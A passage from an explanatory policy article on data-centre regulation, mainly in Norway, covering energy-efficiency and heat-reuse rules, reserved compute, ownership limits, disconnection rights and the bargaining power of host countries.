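Germany instead regulates the building's energy efficiency. A data centre that opens after 30 June 2026 must have a power usage effectiveness of 1.2 or less, compared with a world average of about 1.58, according to a survey of seven countries by the law firm Slaughter and May and its partners. The illustrative site just complies, because 125 of its 150 MW reach the computers. A site at the world average would need 197.5 MW to run the same computers, so the rule saves about 416,000 MWh a year.

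The German law, passed in 2023, also requires new sites to reuse a growing share of their energy as heat: 10% for those opening from July 2026, 15% from July 2027 and 20% from July 2028. At 20%, the operator of the illustrative site would have to find users for 263,000 MWh of heat, enough for some 33,000 flats of the kind assumed earlier. The law makes exceptions, for instance where the operator of a nearby heating network turns down heat offered at cost. Without these exceptions, the law would rule out most remote places with cheap power. Norway so far requires only that developers of sites above 2 MW analyse whether reuse would pay, and is studying binding rules for 2028.

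Officials can measure a data centre's efficiency without judging what its computers do, so a cryptocurrency mine in a cold valley can pass Germany's efficiency test more easily than a hospital's server room. Spain plans a stronger penalty than a fine. Its draft rules would make grid access depend on meeting efficiency and reporting requirements, according to Slaughter and May.

### Reserved compute and local owners

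Norwegian data centres have no duty to offer compute to Norwegian users, as Conservative members of parliament pointed out in Digi.no's *Høyre og SV etterlyser konsesjonskrav for datasentre* when they called for licences in the summer of 2026. The promise of priority access in Narvik contained no numbers. A ten-year agreement with the region's university is more definite. According to Tung's letter, the site's owners guaranteed 100 million kroner, or about $1 million a year, to build up AI expertise in Narvik and northern Norway.

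Norway already requires owners of larger hydropower plants to sell up to a tenth of their output to the host municipalities at close to cost price. If the illustrative site had to sell 1% of its compute on the same terms, Norwegian users would get 1,000 chips, over three times as many as the national supercomputer has. The owner would lose about $14.7 million a year in rent and receive $9 million to cover its costs, a net loss of about $6 million, or 0.4% of revenue. Reserving 10% would cost the owner about $57 million a year, roughly a ninth of the site's profit before tax, and Norwegian researchers and hospitals might not be able to use that many chips.

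A state that wants chips reserved for domestic users has to set that condition before the owner rents the building to a single customer. After that, the chips may belong to the tenant or be committed to it by contract. The condition also has to cover replacement chips, or the hospitals' share will be obsolete in five years. Officials can easily measure compliance by counting chip-hours, but they still have to decide which domestic users get them.

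Hydropower rules also affect how much a municipality earns. It can claim the cheap power only up to the amount its own area needs, and the rest goes to the county. Counting a data centre towards local need could therefore give a municipality more cheap power to use or resell. The energy ministry excluded data centres from local need in May 2026. The Centre Party told Teige that, under the December agreement, municipalities can keep counting data centres whose owners made a final investment decision before 6 May, and that the government will consider including part of the power used by new ones.

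Ownership rules are harder to justify legally. The Greens want data centres to have Norwegian or European owners, while the Socialist Left and the Red Party want authorities to be able to demand Norwegian control. A rule that favoured Norwegian private investors over German ones would probably break single-market law. In 2007 the EFTA Court, which rules on single-market law for Norway and Iceland, found that Norway's hydropower licensing rules discriminated unlawfully between public and private owners. Norway then required at least two thirds public ownership of large plants, which limits Norwegian and foreign private investors alike. According to Viseth, the government is considering state ownership of some data centres. That would be easier to defend in court than a preference for private Norwegian owners.

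A government can block a particular buyer by screening foreign investment. In Germany, a data centre can count as critical from 3.5 MW, and an investor from outside the EU must notify the government before acquiring 10% of the votes in one that does. The Dutch telecoms rules start at 50 MW. Britain requires notification for data infrastructure, and France considers a site's size, the number of sites and how sensitive the customers are. These rules mainly target takeovers, so a foreign company that builds its own data centre may escape them. They also don't cover a change of tenant, which in Narvik mattered more than the change of owner.

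### The right to cut supply

Grid companies can disconnect customers in an emergency to prevent a wider blackout. A host region can require them to disconnect large data centres first. A 2025 Texas law, for example, requires large new customers, generally those of 75 MW or more, to be ready to reduce their load before homes lose power.

The right to disconnect a data centre is valuable in a real shortage but wasteful as a way of lowering prices. In the earlier example of a small price zone, a 100 MW data centre raised other customers' bills by $19.5 million over 500 winter hours. Switching it off for those hours would cost its owner about $56 million in lost rent. The owner would do better to keep it running and pay the other customers $19.5 million, which would leave them no worse off than if it were switched off. When there isn't enough electricity at any price, payments can't make up for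 the missing power, but disconnecting the data centre protects the supply to homes.

The trade association NDI wants some of the load protected from forced disconnection and from having the authorities call on its backup generators. This is reasonable for a building that runs emergency services, but if every tenant qualified, little load would be left to cut. An operator can separate protected load from the rest more easily if the grid agreement requires separate circuits before construction, so the right to cut power also depends on early decisions.

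### Which hosts can insist?

Jóhannesson warns that data centres will go to other countries if Norway's measures harm them badly, and that Norwegian suppliers will lose the work. The threat is weaker because Norway doesn't have room for every applicant. If nine tenths of the 9,100 MW in the queue left, the remaining 910 MW would still exceed the total for all the data centres now connected. Which applicants leave matters more to Norway, and that depends on the measure. A uniform charge drives away those with the lowest profit margins, while slow and unclear rules drive away those with the best alternatives.

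Delay costs investors more than most charges would. A surcharge of $10 per MWh on the illustrative site is worth about $110 million over twelve years. Norway's pause of almost nine months costs $600 million if it holds up a site that was otherwise ready, by the same method that put a year's delay at $825 million. A surcharge would have to reach at least $55 per MWh to cost as much. In *Forvirret av datasenter-frysen?* (Sævold, 2026), the technology veteran Haakon Bryhni calls the pause "an eternity in the AI industry". A host that wants both money and investors should therefore prefer a high price with a quick answer. Norway has instead chosen to make investors wait, and they still don't know what the price will be.

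The pause has not driven investors away so far. On 2 December, three weeks after it began, Nscale acquired an option to buy a planned 360 MW data centre in Bjerkreim, in south-western Norway, that is still in the queue for a grid connection. The option commits Nscale to little, but it shows that the company has not given up on Norway.

Investors' alternatives nearby are also getting worse. In February 2026 Norway's Liberal Party opposed licences partly because Sweden and Denmark had nothing similar. By October Denmark had put large data centres last in its queue for grid connections. On 30 November its grid operator said it had no capacity for new data centres until it expanded the grid or introduced new kinds of connection, according to *Batteries and data centres shut out of Danish grid for now* (Green, 2026). Sweden and Finland remain serious competitors, but investors would gain less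 by moving there if those countries adopted similar charges.

Québec and Iceland can also insist on terms. Québec has cheap power, trusted courts and nearby American customers. Iceland has so little spare electricity that its power companies already choose between industries. Ireland can insist because cloud companies have built so much around Dublin that they want to expand there despite expensive power.

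Thailand has a weaker bargaining position because Malaysia and Indonesia offer similar sites. It can still require developers to guarantee payment for the power lines they order, because it loses little if those who refuse go elsewhere. The Gulf states have energy and money but need US permission to import chips, which limits the terms they can set for American companies. Kyrgyzstan has cheap power but almost no applicants, so it would have to offer concessions to attract developers before it could make demands of them.

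Norway gave away part of its bargaining power before it set terms. Developers hold 4,200 MW of reservations that they got for free, and Statnett has left these in place. It also kept existing reservations when it stopped new ones in the far north earlier in the year, according to Statnett's *Svarbrev* (2026). It is easy to defend withdrawing a reservation because a project has stalled, but much harder to defend adding a charge to one on which a company has already spent money.
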